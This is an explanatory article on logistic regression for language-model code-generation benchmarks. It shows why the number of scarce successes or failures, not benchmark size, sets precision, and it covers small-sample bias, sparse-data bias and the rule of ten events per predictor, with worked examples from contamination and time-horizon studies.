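# Logistic Regression on Few Successes in Language-Model Code Generation

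## What does a logistic regression of code-generation results estimate?

Logistic regression relates a yes/no outcome to measured features. Researchers who study language models use it to relate success at programming to features of the problem, such as the length of a correct program or the time a human needs to write one. They usually take one model at a time, run it on a benchmark (a fixed collection of programming problems, or tasks), record which tasks it solved, and fit a regression to those results. The regression estimates how strongly a feature is associated with success and gives a range of values that are plausible given the data.

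The width of that range depends less on the size of the benchmark than one might expect. What matters most is the number of results of the scarcer kind, which are successes for a weak model and failures for a strong one. (Statisticians also use the word "model" for a fitted equation. Here a model is always a language model, and the equation is a regression.)

### How a program becomes a 0 or a 1

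A task usually combines a description of what a program should do with tests, which pair inputs with the correct outputs. An attempt is one program that a model generates for a task. Software runs the attempt in a sandbox, an isolated environment where faulty or malicious code can do little harm, and compares its outputs with the expected ones. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) introduced HumanEval, a benchmark designed to be scored this way, which has 164 hand-written Python tasks and an average of 7.7 tests per task. The common alternative was to measure how closely a program's text matched a reference solution. That works badly because very different programs can do the same job, and Chen and colleagues found that incorrect programs often scored higher on text similarity than correct ones.

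An attempt normally counts as a success only if it passes every test. Jadhav, La Placa and colleagues (2026), in *Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation*, apply this rule to HumanEval+, a version of HumanEval with roughly 764 tests per task. A program that fails one of those tests gets the same 0 as a program that crashes immediately. Whether an attempt succeeds therefore depends on the tests. When Liu, Xia and colleagues (2023), in *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?*, scored models on HumanEval and then HumanEval+, the first-attempt success rate fell by up to 19.3%.

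A solution can also score 0 for reasons other than a bad algorithm. In *Where Do LLMs Still Struggle?*, Molzam Sharifloo, Heydari and colleagues (2025) describe a task whose tests required the answer in quotation marks. The models returned digits without the quotation marks and failed.

Some tasks are scored on a scale, so researchers have to choose a cut-off for success. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025), a study from the research non-profit METR, set a threshold for each such task to represent human performance and counted scores that reached it as successes.

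After scoring, the data have one row per attempt. Each row holds the task's feature, x, and the outcome, y, which is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. The worked examples below assume one attempt per task.

### The equation and the odds ratio

Let p be the probability that the model succeeds on a task with feature x. The odds of success are p/(1 − p), so a probability of 60% corresponds to odds of 1.5 and a probability of 40% to odds of about 0.67. Logistic regression assumes that the natural logarithm of the odds changes along a straight line as x changes:

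log(p/(1 − p)) = a + bx

The equation uses log odds because they can take any value, as a straight line can, while the probability they correspond to always stays between 0 and 1. The intercept a is the log odds when x is 0. The slope b is usually the quantity of interest. Raising x by one unit adds b to the log odds, which multiplies the odds by exp(b), the odds ratio. An odds ratio of 1 means no association between the feature and success.

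Readers often confuse an odds ratio with a ratio of probabilities. If a model solves 60% of short tasks and 40% of long ones, it succeeds 1.5 times as often on the short ones, but the odds ratio is (0.60/0.40)/(0.40/0.60), or 2.25. If it solves 6% and 4%, the ratio of probabilities is still 1.5, but the odds ratio is 1.53. The two measures get closer as successes become rarer.

The feature can be a yes/no property or a measurement. *Understanding Defects in Generated Codes by Language Models* (2024) reports a regression of success on cyclomatic complexity, a measure of how much branching a program contains. METR uses the time a human expert needs for the task, and fits a separate curve for each model. Nguyen and Fithian reanalysed METR's results for 26 models on 228 tasks in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026). They write human time in logarithms to base 2, so one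 unit of x is a doubling of human time, and the odds ratio is the factor by which the odds of success change with each doubling. METR's headline figure for each model, the 50% time horizon, is the human time at which a + bx equals 0 and the probability of success is one half.

Even when data are plentiful, b has two limitations. First, it assumes a straight-line relationship, which can be wrong in places. Nguyen and Fithian found that difficulty for the models hardly rises between human times of about 2 and 30 minutes but climbs almost linearly elsewhere, so a single slope averages over regions that behave differently. Second, b describes an association, which need not be causal. Xie, Xie and colleagues (2024) found in *CodeBenchGen* that GPT-4 and DeepSeek-Coder-33B both did worse when the target program was longer or contained more function calls. Longer programs tend to contain more calls,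 so the slope from a regression on length alone would include some of the effect of the calls.

### Choosing the coefficients

Software estimates a and b by maximum likelihood, which means finding the coefficients that make the observed results most probable. For any candidate pair, the equation gives each task a probability of success, p. The probability of the observed result on that task is p if the model succeeded and 1 − p if it failed. The likelihood is the product of these probabilities over all tasks, and the software adjusts a and b until it cannot increase the likelihood further.

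The multiplication assumes that the results are independent once x is known. Nguyen and Fithian call this assumption "certainly wrong" for METR's data, where tasks from the same family resemble one another. They add that the fitted curve may still be right.

For a yes/no feature nobody needs the search, because the answer follows from four counts. Capital letters keep these counts apart from the coefficients a and b:

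| | Successes | Failures |
|---|---|---|
| Short tasks | A | B |
| Long tasks | C | D |

With x = 1 for short tasks and x = 0 for long ones, the maximum-likelihood odds ratio is (A/B)/(C/D), or AD/(BC). If any of the counts is zero, the ratio is zero, infinite or undefined.

### Standard errors, intervals and tests

A second batch of tasks of the same kind would give a somewhat different b. The standard error, SE, estimates how much b would typically vary from batch to batch. For the two-by-two table there is a simple formula, which the CBU statistics Wiki's *Testing an odds ratio* gives in its squared form:

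SE = √(1/A + 1/B + 1/C + 1/D)

A 95% confidence interval for the odds ratio runs from exp(b − 1.96·SE) to exp(b + 1.96·SE). The formula uses 1.96 because 95% of a normal distribution lies within 1.96 standard deviations of its mean. If researchers repeated the study many times and computed an interval each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true odds ratio, provided the normal approximation holds. Because the interval is calculated on the log scale, it extends further above the estimated odds ratio than below it.

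A p-value is the probability of getting a result at least as far from "no association" as the observed one if the true odds ratio were 1. By convention researchers call a result significant when the p-value is below 0.05. Two tests supply most of the p-values in this field:

- In a Wald test, the default in most software, the analyst divides b by its standard error and compares the result with the normal distribution. A value beyond 1.96 in either direction is significant.
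- In a likelihood-ratio test, the analyst fits the regression with the feature and again without it, doubles the difference between the two log likelihoods, and compares the result with a chi-square distribution with one degree of freedom. A value above 3.84 is significant.

Both tests rely on approximations that improve as the counts grow, and the Wald test in particular can be very inaccurate when the counts are small. The regression on cyclomatic complexity gave a p-value of 0.418, so the data are compatible with no association but don't establish that there is none. Readers would need a confidence interval to see how large an effect remains possible.

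### The same 200 tasks, with 100 successes or with 10

Suppose a benchmark has 100 short tasks and 100 long ones. The table gives invented results for two models. The stronger model solves 60 short tasks and 40 long ones, and the weaker model solves 6 short tasks and 4 long ones.

| Invented example | Short: successes, failures | Long: successes, failures | Odds ratio | SE | 95% interval | Wald p | Likelihood-ratio p |
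|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger model | 60, 40 | 40, 60 | 2.25 | 0.289 | 1.28 to 3.96 | 0.005 | 0.005 |
| Weaker model | 6, 94 | 4, 96 | 1.53 | 0.662 | 0.42 to 5.60 | 0.52 | 0.52 |

Both rows have the same number of tasks, but the data exclude an odds ratio of 1 only for the stronger model. For the weaker model, the data are compatible with short tasks having anywhere from less than half to more than five times the odds of success of long ones.

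The p-values differ partly because the weaker model's odds ratio is smaller. If its ten successes split 7 and 3, its odds ratio would be 2.43, larger than the stronger model's, but the interval would be 0.61 to 9.69, which still includes 1.

The interval is wide because the formula adds reciprocals of the counts, and small counts have large reciprocals. The weaker model's 6 and 4 successes add 1/6 + 1/4, or 0.417, to the squared standard error, while its 190 failures add 1/94 + 1/96, or 0.021. The 10 successes therefore account for 95% of the total. With the successes unchanged, ten times as many failures would lower the standard error only from 0.662 to 0.647, and half as many would raise it to 0.677. A benchmark would need about 1,050 tasks to match the stronger model's standard error at the weaker model's success rates.

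The formula also implies that the standard error is at least 2/√s with s total successes, however many failures there are. It can get close to that minimum only if the successes split evenly between short and long tasks. With 10 successes, the interval must therefore extend at least a factor of 3.5 above and below the estimate. The minimum factor is 2.4 with 20 successes and 1.5 with 100.

Wang (2020), in *Logistic Regression for Massive Data with Rare Events*, proved a general version of this for regressions with any number of features. When one outcome is rare, the variance of the maximum-likelihood estimates is inversely proportional to the count of that outcome and does not depend on the total sample size. Wang also showed that an analyst can discard most of the common outcomes with no loss of precision in the limit, as long as those that remain still far outnumber the rare ones. The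 proof assumes that the rare outcomes become numerous, so it supports measuring evidence by their count but does not show that the usual formulas are accurate with six successes.

The same reasoning applies to a measured feature such as human time. Each task contributes to the precision of b in proportion to p(1 − p) times the squared distance of its x from a weighted average. The product p(1 − p) is 0.25 for a task the model solves half the time, 0.0475 at a 5% chance of success and 0.0196 at 98%. It is always smaller than both p and 1 − p, so its sum over the benchmark cannot exceed the expected number of successes or the expected number of failures. The count of the rarer outcome is therefore a better measure of the information in the results than the number of tasks, which can be very misleading.

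### Strong models with few failures

The formula treats successes and failures alike. If a model fails 4 of 100 short tasks and 6 of 100 long ones, the odds ratio for success is again 1.53, with the same interval of 0.42 to 5.60, even though the model solved 190 of the 200 tasks.

Real benchmarks now routinely produce such results. Molzam Sharifloo and colleagues gave six models one attempt at each of HumanEval's 164 tasks. Llama-3.3-70B failed 32 and Claude Sonnet-4 failed 2. By the floor above, with failures in place of successes, a regression on a yes/no feature could at best estimate the odds ratio for Llama-3.3-70B to within a factor of 2 in either direction. For Claude Sonnet-4, the factor would be 16 at best, with one failure in each group. If both failures fell in the same group, the estimated odds ratio would be infinite or zero.

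METR has run into the same shortage with much harder tasks. Its *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) acknowledges that the newest models fail relatively few tasks in the suite. METR had just enlarged the suite from 170 tasks to 228, and increased the number that take a human eight hours or more from 14 to 31. For Claude Opus 4.5, the upper end of the confidence interval fell from 4.4 times the estimated time horizon to 2.3 times. If precision depended on the total number of tasks, the 34% increase should have lowered the upper end only to about 3.6 times. If it depended on the number of long tasks, where a strong model's failures concentrate, the upper end should have fallen to about 2.7 times, which is closer to the actual result. This check is rough, because METR also revised 53 existing tasks and computes its intervals by resampling. A forum post, *You’re gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR*,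 also explains the wide intervals by saying that the most informative tasks are those of a length at which the model succeeds about half the time, and that the suite has few tasks that long. Since May 2026, the page where METR publishes its estimates, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, has carried a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks.

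## What do studies with few successes look like?

Successes are few when a model is weak, when the tasks are hard, or when an analyst divides the tasks into small groups. All three conditions were present in *To the Cutoff... and Beyond?* by Roberts, Thakur and colleagues (ICLR 2024). They asked whether models solve older programming tasks partly because they saw those tasks or their solutions during training. Such exposure, called contamination, makes a benchmark score a poor guide to how a model will do on new tasks.

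### A comparison around the training cutoff

Every model has a training cutoff, the date at which its training text ends. The model may have seen any task published before the cutoff, but should have seen few published later. Roberts and colleagues chose two websites that had published tasks for years before and after the cutoff. They were following up informal checks, including a March 2023 post in which Horace He reported that GPT-4 had solved 10 of 10 easy tasks from before 2021 and 0 of 10 recent ones.

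A drop like that could also mean that the recent tasks are harder. Roberts and colleagues therefore looked at how often each task appears on GitHub, a website where programmers share code. If copies on GitHub helped a model, it should do better on widely copied tasks, but only on those from before its cutoff. In the slides for their talk, Roberts and colleagues list what they would need to see to conclude that contamination had occurred:

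- before the cutoff, a positive association between a task's presence on GitHub and the model's pass rate;
- after the cutoff, no such association;
- ideally, a statistically significant difference between the two.

The number of successes matters most for the requirement of "no association" after the cutoff, because fewer successes make that requirement easier to meet. An estimate can miss significance because copies on GitHub no longer help, or because there are too few successes to tell whether they help.

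### Five models and two sources of tasks

The five models were GPT-4, GPT-3.5-Turbo and text-davinci-002 from OpenAI, Code Bison from Google, and a 34-billion-parameter version of Code Llama from Meta. GPT-4 and GPT-3.5-Turbo have a cutoff of September 2021. Google had not published one for Code Bison, so Roberts and colleagues assumed February 2023, the cutoff of two related models. Each model made one attempt per task.

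Codeforces, the larger source, hosts programming competitions. The models wrote a program for each task, and the researchers ran it on the site's test cases. The GPT models were tested on about 6,700 tasks from before the cutoff and 1,378 from after it.

Project Euler publishes mathematical puzzles whose answer is usually a single number. It supplied 765 earlier tasks and 72 later ones (72 is the figure in the paper's tables; its text gives 73). People normally write a program to find the answer, but Roberts and colleagues asked the models for the answer alone. A success is therefore a correct number, which is weak evidence of whether the model could have written the program and may be better evidence of memorisation. In their slides, they write that they are fairly sure some memorisation occurred because the models got any answers right at all.

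The regressions had two predictors, both in logarithms:

log(p/(1 − p)) = a + b₁ log(difficulty) + b₂ log(GitHub presence)

Difficulty is the score each website gives its tasks. GitHub presence is the number of times a task's name or ID appears in public repositories that mention the website. It is a rough measure of what a model saw in training, because it counts mentions even without a solution and includes some added after the GPT cutoff. The researchers collected it in mid-2023, nearly two years after that cutoff.

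Roberts and colleagues report ten separate regressions of pass rate, split by model, website and side of the cutoff. No regression draws on the successes in another, so the 765 earlier Project Euler tasks, for example, don't make the slope for the 72 later ones more precise.

### What the main regressions found

The table gives the odds ratios for GitHub presence. An increase of one unit in the natural logarithm of mentions means 2.7 times as many mentions, so the ratio of 1.476 means that the odds of success were about 48% higher for a task with 2.7 times as many mentions as another task of the same difficulty.

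| Model and website | Tasks before cutoff | Odds ratio before (95% interval) | Tasks after cutoff | Odds ratio after (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, Codeforces | 6,693 | 1.044 (1.038 to 1.050) | 1,378 | 1.000 (0.986 to 1.014) |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo, Codeforces | 6,692 | 1.023 (1.017 to 1.030) | 1,378 | 1.014 (0.998 to 1.030) |
| Code Bison, Codeforces | 7,807 | 1.033 (1.027 to 1.040) | 217 | 1.023 (0.978 to 1.071) |
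| GPT-4, Project Euler | 765 | 1.476 (1.127 to 1.947) | 72 | no successes |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo, Project Euler | 765 | 1.274 (0.954 to 1.714) | 72 | no successes |

On Codeforces, GPT-4 fits the contamination pattern well. Its odds ratio was above 1 before the cutoff and almost exactly 1 afterwards, and the later interval excludes the earlier estimate. (The Codeforces intervals are very narrow partly because the regressions count every test case as a separate trial.)

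The results for Code Bison are much weaker evidence, although they also go from significant to not significant. The later interval runs from 0.978 to 1.071, which includes both 1 and the earlier estimate of 1.033, so the association may have vanished or may not have changed at all. Roberts and colleagues acknowledge this and blame the small number of tasks after Code Bison's cutoff.

Pass rates on Codeforces also fell sharply after the cutoff, from 37% to 16% for GPT-4 and from 27% to 13% for GPT-3.5-Turbo. Roberts and colleagues used a chi-square test to check whether the later tasks had a different mix of difficulty, and found no significant difference (a statistic of 0.073, p = 0.995). But they appear to have computed the statistic from proportions instead of counts. With counts it would be 1,378 times as large, or about 100, and highly significant. They acknowledge in their slides that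 the Codeforces tasks shifted in many ways. The regressions include difficulty as a predictor, so the slopes for GitHub presence are partly adjusted for this shift, unlike the raw pass rates.

### Two models with too few successes to analyse

The table omits text-davinci-002 and Code Llama, which Roberts and colleagues left out of the main analysis because both models passed less than 1% on Codeforces, before and after the cutoff. An earlier preprint, *Data Contamination Through the Lens of Time* (Roberts, Thakur and colleagues, 2023), covered only the two GPT models and noted in a footnote that it had left out text-davinci-002.

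For Code Llama, the researchers randomly sampled more than 2,800 earlier tasks and more than 500 later ones. A success rate of less than 1% means fewer than about 28 successes before the cutoff and fewer than about 5 after it. These limits hold even if "less than 1%" refers to the average share of test cases passed, because the share of tasks that a model solves completely cannot exceed that average. The paper gives no sample size for text-davinci-002. On the full Codeforces collection, 1% would be about 67 earlier tasks and 14 later ones.

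Suppose an analyst had gone ahead with 28 and 5 successes, and had simply compared widely copied tasks with rarely copied ones. With the minimum standard error of 2/√s, the 95% interval would extend a factor of 2.1 either side of the earlier estimate and about 6 either side of the later one. The contamination question depends on the change between them. Squared standard errors add, which gives

√(4/28 + 4/5) = 0.97

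and an interval of at least a factor of 6.7 in each direction. The association would have to shrink nearly sevenfold for the change to reach significance, even under these ideal conditions.

Leaving the two models out was therefore reasonable. Roberts and colleagues gave their reason and released the raw outputs for text-davinci-002. But the omission leaves open whether either model was contaminated. A low pass rate doesn't rule out contamination, since a model might solve only the few tasks it has memorised.

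### How many Project Euler tasks did the models solve?

On the earlier Project Euler tasks, GPT-4's odds ratio of 1.476 had a p-value of 0.005, while GPT-3.5-Turbo's ratio of 1.274 had a p-value of 0.100. The two intervals overlap widely, so this alone doesn't show that the models differ. (The preprint gave nearly the same estimates with faulty intervals.)

A reader judging these results would want to know how many tasks each model solved. The tables give the number of observations, 765, but not the number of successes. The README in Roberts and Thakur's code repository identifies eval/euler.csv as the final data for the analysis, so a reader could look for the count there.

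The published tables do allow a lower limit. They give the log likelihood of each regression, which is −170.511 for GPT-4. A maximum-likelihood regression with predictors can never fit worse than one with only an intercept, which would give every task the same probability of success, s/765. The log likelihood of that simpler regression depends only on the number of successes:

s·log(s/765) + (765 − s)·log(1 − s/765)

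With 44 successes this comes to −168.4, which is impossible because it is better than the reported fit. With 45 it comes to −171.1, which is possible, so GPT-4 must have solved at least 45 tasks, or 5.9%. The same calculation for GPT-3.5-Turbo, with a log likelihood of −140.542, gives at least 35 tasks, or 4.6%. The true counts are probably higher, because difficulty was a strong predictor and must have improved the fit considerably.

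Neither model solved any of the later tasks. The software still returned an odds ratio of 1.000 for GitHub presence, with an interval from zero to infinity, and the slides record this as "No association (by default)".

Even if nothing had changed at the cutoff, the later regression would have had too few successes to estimate a slope with any useful precision. At the minimum rates above, 72 tasks would yield about four successes for GPT-4 and three for GPT-3.5-Turbo. The design could therefore hardly have tested the "no association" requirement on Project Euler.

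The fall in the number of successes is more informative than the later slope. If each later task had been as easy for the model as the average earlier one, and the results were independent, the chance of no successes in 72 attempts would be at most 1.3% for GPT-4 and 3.4% for GPT-3.5-Turbo. Greater difficulty could still explain part of the fall, although the difficulty scores of the Project Euler tasks show no clear shift, even after the chi-square statistic is rescaled to counts (about 1.9, p = 0.58).

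### Finite-element tasks in November 2026

Models have improved a lot since GPT-4, but the problem persists on hard tasks. In *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models*, Hamdi, Shor and Lejeune (2026) tested 15 models, including Claude Fable 5.1, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon, on 17 tasks in finite element analysis. Engineers use this method to calculate how a structure bends, stretches or vibrates, by dividing the structure into small pieces. Each model attempted each task five times and could not run its code. An attempt succeeded if its outputs matched those of a reference program on every test input.

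The successes and failures cluster heavily by task, although each model's total looks large enough. Out of 85 attempts per model, the totals range from 28 successes for DeepSeek V4 Flash to 74 for Claude Fable 5.1. In one task, the models had to write the formulas for a triangular element used in modelling thin plates. They succeeded in only 4 of 75 attempts, two by Claude Fable 5.1 and two by Gemini 4 Argon. In another, which asked for a triangular mesh on a disc, 14 models succeeded every time and the remaining model succeeded four times out of five.

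These two tasks reveal very little about why models fail. All 75 attempts at the plate-element task have the same values for length, difficulty and every other task feature. Of the 15 models, 12 failed all five attempts at one task and passed all five at the other. Any feature that differs between the tasks would therefore predict each of these models' ten results perfectly, so an analyst cannot tell which feature explains the failures.

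Four of the benchmark's tasks allow a better comparison because each comes in two versions, one that supplies all the helper functions (ready-made pieces of the program) and one that supplies none. Each model made 20 attempts with helpers and 20 without. The table shows four of the models, with odds ratios calculated from the per-task counts that Hamdi and colleagues published.

| Model | Successes with helpers (of 20) | Successes without helpers (of 20) | Odds ratio | 95% interval |
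|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 20 | 14 | infinite | not defined |
| GPT-6 Astra | 19 | 13 | 10.2 | 1.1 to 93 |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 12 | 1 | 28.5 | 3.2 to 257 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 11 | 0 | infinite | not defined |

All 15 models had fewer successes without the helpers, so the direction of the effect is fairly clear on these tasks, but its size is uncertain. For 7 of the models, the odds ratio is infinite because the model either never failed with the helpers or never succeeded without them. For the other 8, the interval can span almost two orders of magnitude.

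Even those intervals are probably too narrow, since the formula treats the 20 attempts in each group as independent when they cover only four tasks. For example, five of Claude Fable 5.1's six failures without helpers came from a single plate-bending task. Without the two versions of that task, its record would be 15 out of 15 with helpers and 14 out of 15 without, and the apparent effect of helpers would almost disappear.

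The number of successes also depends on how researchers run the model. When Hamdi and colleagues let DeepSeek V4 Flash run and revise its code in a simple agent, its successes rose from 28 to 56. Their best system, in which GPT-6 Astra wrote the code and Claude Fable 5.1 tested it, succeeded in 79 of 85 attempts. That left only six failures to model with a regression, all in two tasks.

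## Why do effects look too large when successes are few?

An odds ratio estimated from few successes is imprecise and also biased, meaning that its average over many repeated studies would differ from the true value. That average is usually farther from 1 than the true value, so a feature seems to matter more than it does. This small-sample bias arises even when the equation is correct and the tasks are a random sample.

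### Errors near zero do not cancel

A model that succeeds on 2% of long tasks will solve two on average in a benchmark of 100, but one or three successes are also common. Two successes give the correct log odds of −3.89. With three, the estimate is 0.42 too high, and with one it is 0.70 too low. The two errors cancel in the success rate but not in the log odds, because the log-odds curve gets steeper as the rate approaches zero.

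The size of the bias depends on how sharply the curve bends and on how much the estimated rate varies. At a true rate p, the curve's second derivative is (2p − 1)/(p²(1 − p)²). With n tasks, the variance of the estimated rate is p(1 − p)/n. Half the product of the two is the approximate bias of the estimated log odds:

bias ≈ (2p − 1)/(2np(1 − p))

The bias is negative when p is below one half and positive when p is above it. For small p it is close to −1/(2m), where m is the expected number of successes. With ten expected successes, the bias is about −0.05, whether the benchmark has 200 tasks or 20,000.

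An odds ratio compares two groups, so its bias depends on the difference between the groups' biases. The table also includes 100 short tasks, on which the model succeeds 5% of the time.

| Invented example | True success rate | True log odds | Approximate bias | Chance of no success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 short tasks | 5% | −2.944 | −0.095 | 0.6% |
| 100 long tasks | 2% | −3.892 | −0.245 | 13% |

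Both estimates are too low on average, but the one for long tasks is further below its true value, which widens the gap between them. The true log odds ratio is 0.947, and the formula gives an average estimate about 0.15 higher, which corresponds to an odds ratio of about 3.0 instead of 2.58.

The standard error in this example is about 0.85, more than five times the bias, so in a single study random error matters much more than bias. But averaging the estimates from many weak models would reduce the random error and leave the bias unchanged.

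The bias can also make an effect look too small. It is larger in the group with fewer expected successes, which is not always the group with the lower success rate. With 50 short tasks and 500 long ones, the same rates give biases of about −0.19 for short tasks and −0.05 for long ones, so the estimated log odds ratio is about 0.14 too low.

### The 13% of benchmarks with no success

The formula does not account for a problem in the table's last column. If the model solves none of the long tasks, the odds ratio is infinite, so strictly speaking the average estimate is undefined.

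An analyst might drop such results and average the rest. In this example, the exact binomial probabilities then give an average log odds ratio of 0.845, below the true 0.947, because the analyst has discarded the most extreme estimates. But the average odds ratio among the same results is 3.03, above the true 2.58, because exponentiating stretches high estimates more than low ones.

The direction of the bias can therefore depend on the scale and on how the analyst handles infinite estimates. With 500 tasks in each group, this ambiguity practically disappears because a group with no successes is extremely unlikely. The formula then gives an overstatement of only 0.03 in the log odds ratio.

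### The rare-events correction

Political scientists ran into this problem when studying wars. King and Zeng (2001), in *Logistic Regression in Rare Events Data*, describe a dataset of 303,814 yearly observations of pairs of countries, where the pair was at war in only 1,042. They derived a rough approximation to the bias of the intercept for a simplified regression with the slope held fixed, and it is the formula above in a slightly different form.

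In King and Zeng's simulations, the intercept came out too low and the slope too high, a pattern they call typical but not universal. Maximum likelihood forces the average predicted probability to match the observed rate, so an error in one coefficient tends to produce an opposite error in the other.

Their correction estimates the bias of each coefficient from the fitted regression and subtracts it. Suppose the model in the invented example solves 5 short tasks and 2 long ones. The uncorrected odds ratio is 2.58. Subtracting 0.150 from its logarithm leaves 0.797, which corresponds to an odds ratio of 2.22. The correction also slightly reduces the variance of the estimates, but it requires a finite estimate to start from, so it cannot help when a group has no successes. Firth's method, which adds a penalty to the likelihood, gives almost the same answers and also works with no successes in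 a group.

King and Zeng also adjust the predicted probabilities, moving them towards one half to allow for uncertainty in the coefficients. They compared ordinary logistic regression with the full procedure on simulated data, using each to estimate a relative risk, which is the probability of an event at a high value of the predictor divided by the probability at a low value. The true relative risk was about 7. The table lists the average difference between the two methods' estimates, by approximate number of events.

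| Events | Observations | Share of events | Difference in relative risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 500 | 1.1% | 3.32 |
| 11 | 1,000 | 1.1% | 1.73 |
| 14 | 500 | 2.8% | 1.28 |
| 22 | 2,000 | 1.1% | 0.78 |
| 28 | 1,000 | 2.8% | 0.63 |
| 30 | 20,000 | 0.15% | 0.54 |
| 56 | 2,000 | 2.8% | 0.28 |

The difference shrinks steadily as events accumulate. Thirty events among 20,000 observations are hardly better than 28 among 1,000. The name "rare events" is therefore a little misleading, as Paul Allison points out in Statistical Horizons' *logistic regression for rare events*.

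### Many predictors, few successes

Adding predictors makes the shortage of successes worse. To estimate the effect of program length while adjusting for difficulty, a regression in effect compares long and short programs of similar difficulty. Each added predictor divides the successes into smaller groups, until some have one success or none. In *Sparse data bias*, Greenland, Mansournia and Altman (2016) give the resulting inflation of effects that name because it can occur even in large datasets, wherever some combination of predictor and outcome has too few cases.

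Greenland and colleagues' most striking example is a study of 120 patients who needed intensive care after a joint replacement. Before adjustment, the odds ratio for having ever smoked was 10.6. In a regression with 12 predictors, it rose to 65.1 (95% interval 6.3 to 672). The odds ratio for using cement in the operation rose from 1.02, which is practically no association, to 55.8. They consider the smoking estimate especially implausible and attribute the increase to sparse data.

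Odds ratio estimates that move further and further from 1 as the analyst adds predictors have been called the hallmark of sparse-data bias. This pattern is a warning sign but not proof, because adjusting for a feature can also uncover a real effect that the feature had masked. Even with unlimited data, an odds ratio can move away from 1 when a regression gains a predictor that is associated with success. This property is called non-collapsibility, and the shift is small if successes are rare in every group.

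A simple way to check an odds ratio is to change one result and recalculate it. Greenland and colleagues do this with a study of childhood leukaemia in which 3 of 4 sick children, but only 1 of 20 healthy ones, had a father exposed to a high dose of radiation. The odds ratio is 57, but moving one sick child from the exposed group to the unexposed group cuts it to 19. In the finite-element benchmark, one more success without helper functions would also have cut Muse Glimmer 30B's odds ratio sharply, from 28.5 to 13.5.

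### The rule of ten

Medical researchers often guard against these biases with the rule of thumb that a logistic regression should have at least ten results of the rarer outcome for each predictor. They call this ratio events per variable. *Associated-Factor Studies in Biomedical Research* explains that "variable" here means an estimated coefficient other than the intercept, so a feature with four categories counts as three.

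Much of the rule's authority comes from Peduzzi, Concato and colleagues (1996), in *A Simulation Study of the Number of Events per Variable in Logistic Regression Analysis*. They started from a heart-disease trial with 673 patients, 252 deaths and seven predictors, and treated the coefficients fitted to the full data as the true values. They drew 500 samples of 673 patients at each of six ratios, from 2 to 25 deaths per predictor, and refitted the regression to each sample.

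At ten or more deaths per predictor, they found no major problems, and the average bias was within about 10%. At two per predictor (14 deaths in all), the regressions overstated the coefficient for congestive heart failure by 30% on average and the one for the number of diseased arteries by 40%. For every predictor, more than a third of the individual estimates missed the true coefficient by more than its own size. Some of the average biases were negative.

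The study provides limited evidence about ten as a threshold. It used a single dataset with no continuous predictors. At two deaths per predictor, the software failed to reach a stable estimate in 123 of the 500 samples, and Peduzzi and colleagues excluded those 123.

Later simulations suggested that the rule can be too strict or too lenient. *Relaxing the rule of ten events per variable in logistic and Cox regression* (Vittinghoff and McCulloch, 2007) varied many other conditions and found acceptable bias and interval coverage below ten events per predictor in a range of circumstances. Severe problems occurred mainly at two to four. The paper concluded that analysts can relax the rule, particularly when they add predictors only to check whether confounding explains a result. But *Performance of logistic regression modeling* (Courvoisier and colleagues, 2011) found substantial problems in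 many situations even above ten.

### Why the simulations disagreed

van Smeden, de Groot and colleagues (2016), in *No rationale for 1 variable per 10 events criterion for binary logistic regression analysis*, set out to explain the conflict. They simulated 465 scenarios with 10,000 datasets each. In one part of the work they used only continuous predictors, which made separation very unlikely. (Separation means that the predictors split successes from failures perfectly, as when one group has no successes, and leads to infinite estimates.)

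In these scenarios, maximum likelihood always exaggerated real effects. With two predictors and 6 to 10 events per predictor, the estimated log odds ratio was too large by 8.4% on average and by 31% in the worst case. With 12 to 18 events per predictor, it was too large by 4.8% on average and by 11% in the worst case. The bias did not drop sharply at ten events per predictor, and a little remained even at 150.

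Bias also depended on more than the number of events per predictor. It was larger for stronger effects and smaller when there were more results of the common outcome. Adding predictors while keeping the ratio fixed also reduced bias, because it increased the total number of events. At ten events per predictor, a regression with one predictor has 10 events and a regression with four has 40.

The rest of the disagreement came from separated datasets. In the group of scenarios with the fewest events, van Smeden and colleagues found that 13% of datasets were separated. For a yes/no predictor, the average bias in the log odds ratio was +2.26 when they kept whatever number the software returned for those datasets, and −0.10 when they removed them. In the invented example above, removing the infinite estimates also turns an overstatement into an understatement.

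They also took a single scenario, with only four successes and four failures, and varied only the rule for discarding datasets. When they discarded every dataset with an estimated odds ratio above 50 or below 1/50, the bias was 0.19. When they relied on the software's convergence warning instead, the bias ranged from 0.86 to 41.3 depending on the settings, because the warning missed many separated datasets. Earlier researchers had used different discarding rules, so their recommendations partly reflected which simulated datasets they had discarded.

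Van Smeden and colleagues conclude that the evidence for a minimum of ten events per predictor is weak. Bias did fall in their results as events per predictor rose, however, so the ratio is still useful as a quick warning. At two or three events per predictor, ordinary estimates need to be corrected or interpreted very cautiously. Greenland and colleagues recommend a penalty whenever the ratio falls below four or five.

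A value above ten events per predictor offers much less reassurance. The joint-replacement study had exactly ten and still produced an odds ratio of 65. The rule also doesn't guarantee precision, since a regression with one yes/no predictor and 10 successes satisfies it but has a very wide interval.

### Twelve successes and four predictors

If a model solves 12 of 200 tasks and a researcher regresses success on four yes/no features, there are only three successes per predictor. If each predictor requires ten successes, 12 are enough for one predictor. Four predictors would require 40 successes, or about 670 tasks at the same success rate.

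*Prehabilitative parenteral nutrition and surgery-related muscle loss in patients undergoing major upper gastrointestinal surgery* (2026) reports a regression with six predictors and only 18 events. The researchers warn that the coefficients are prone to bias and instability, and they present the regression as exploratory. They had planned for ten *patients* per predictor instead of ten events, so their 115 patients had looked sufficient. Researchers who count a benchmark's tasks instead of its successes make the same mistake.

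Twelve successes may be worse than the ratio of 3 successes per feature suggests, because Peduzzi and colleagues had 14 deaths even in their worst setting. The features may also be uncommon. If each feature is present in 40 of the 200 tasks and is unrelated to success, the chance that none of the 12 successes has a given feature is 6.3%. If the four features are also independent of each other, the chance that at least one has no successes is about 23%. The regression would then estimate an infinitely strong effect for a feature that has no effect.

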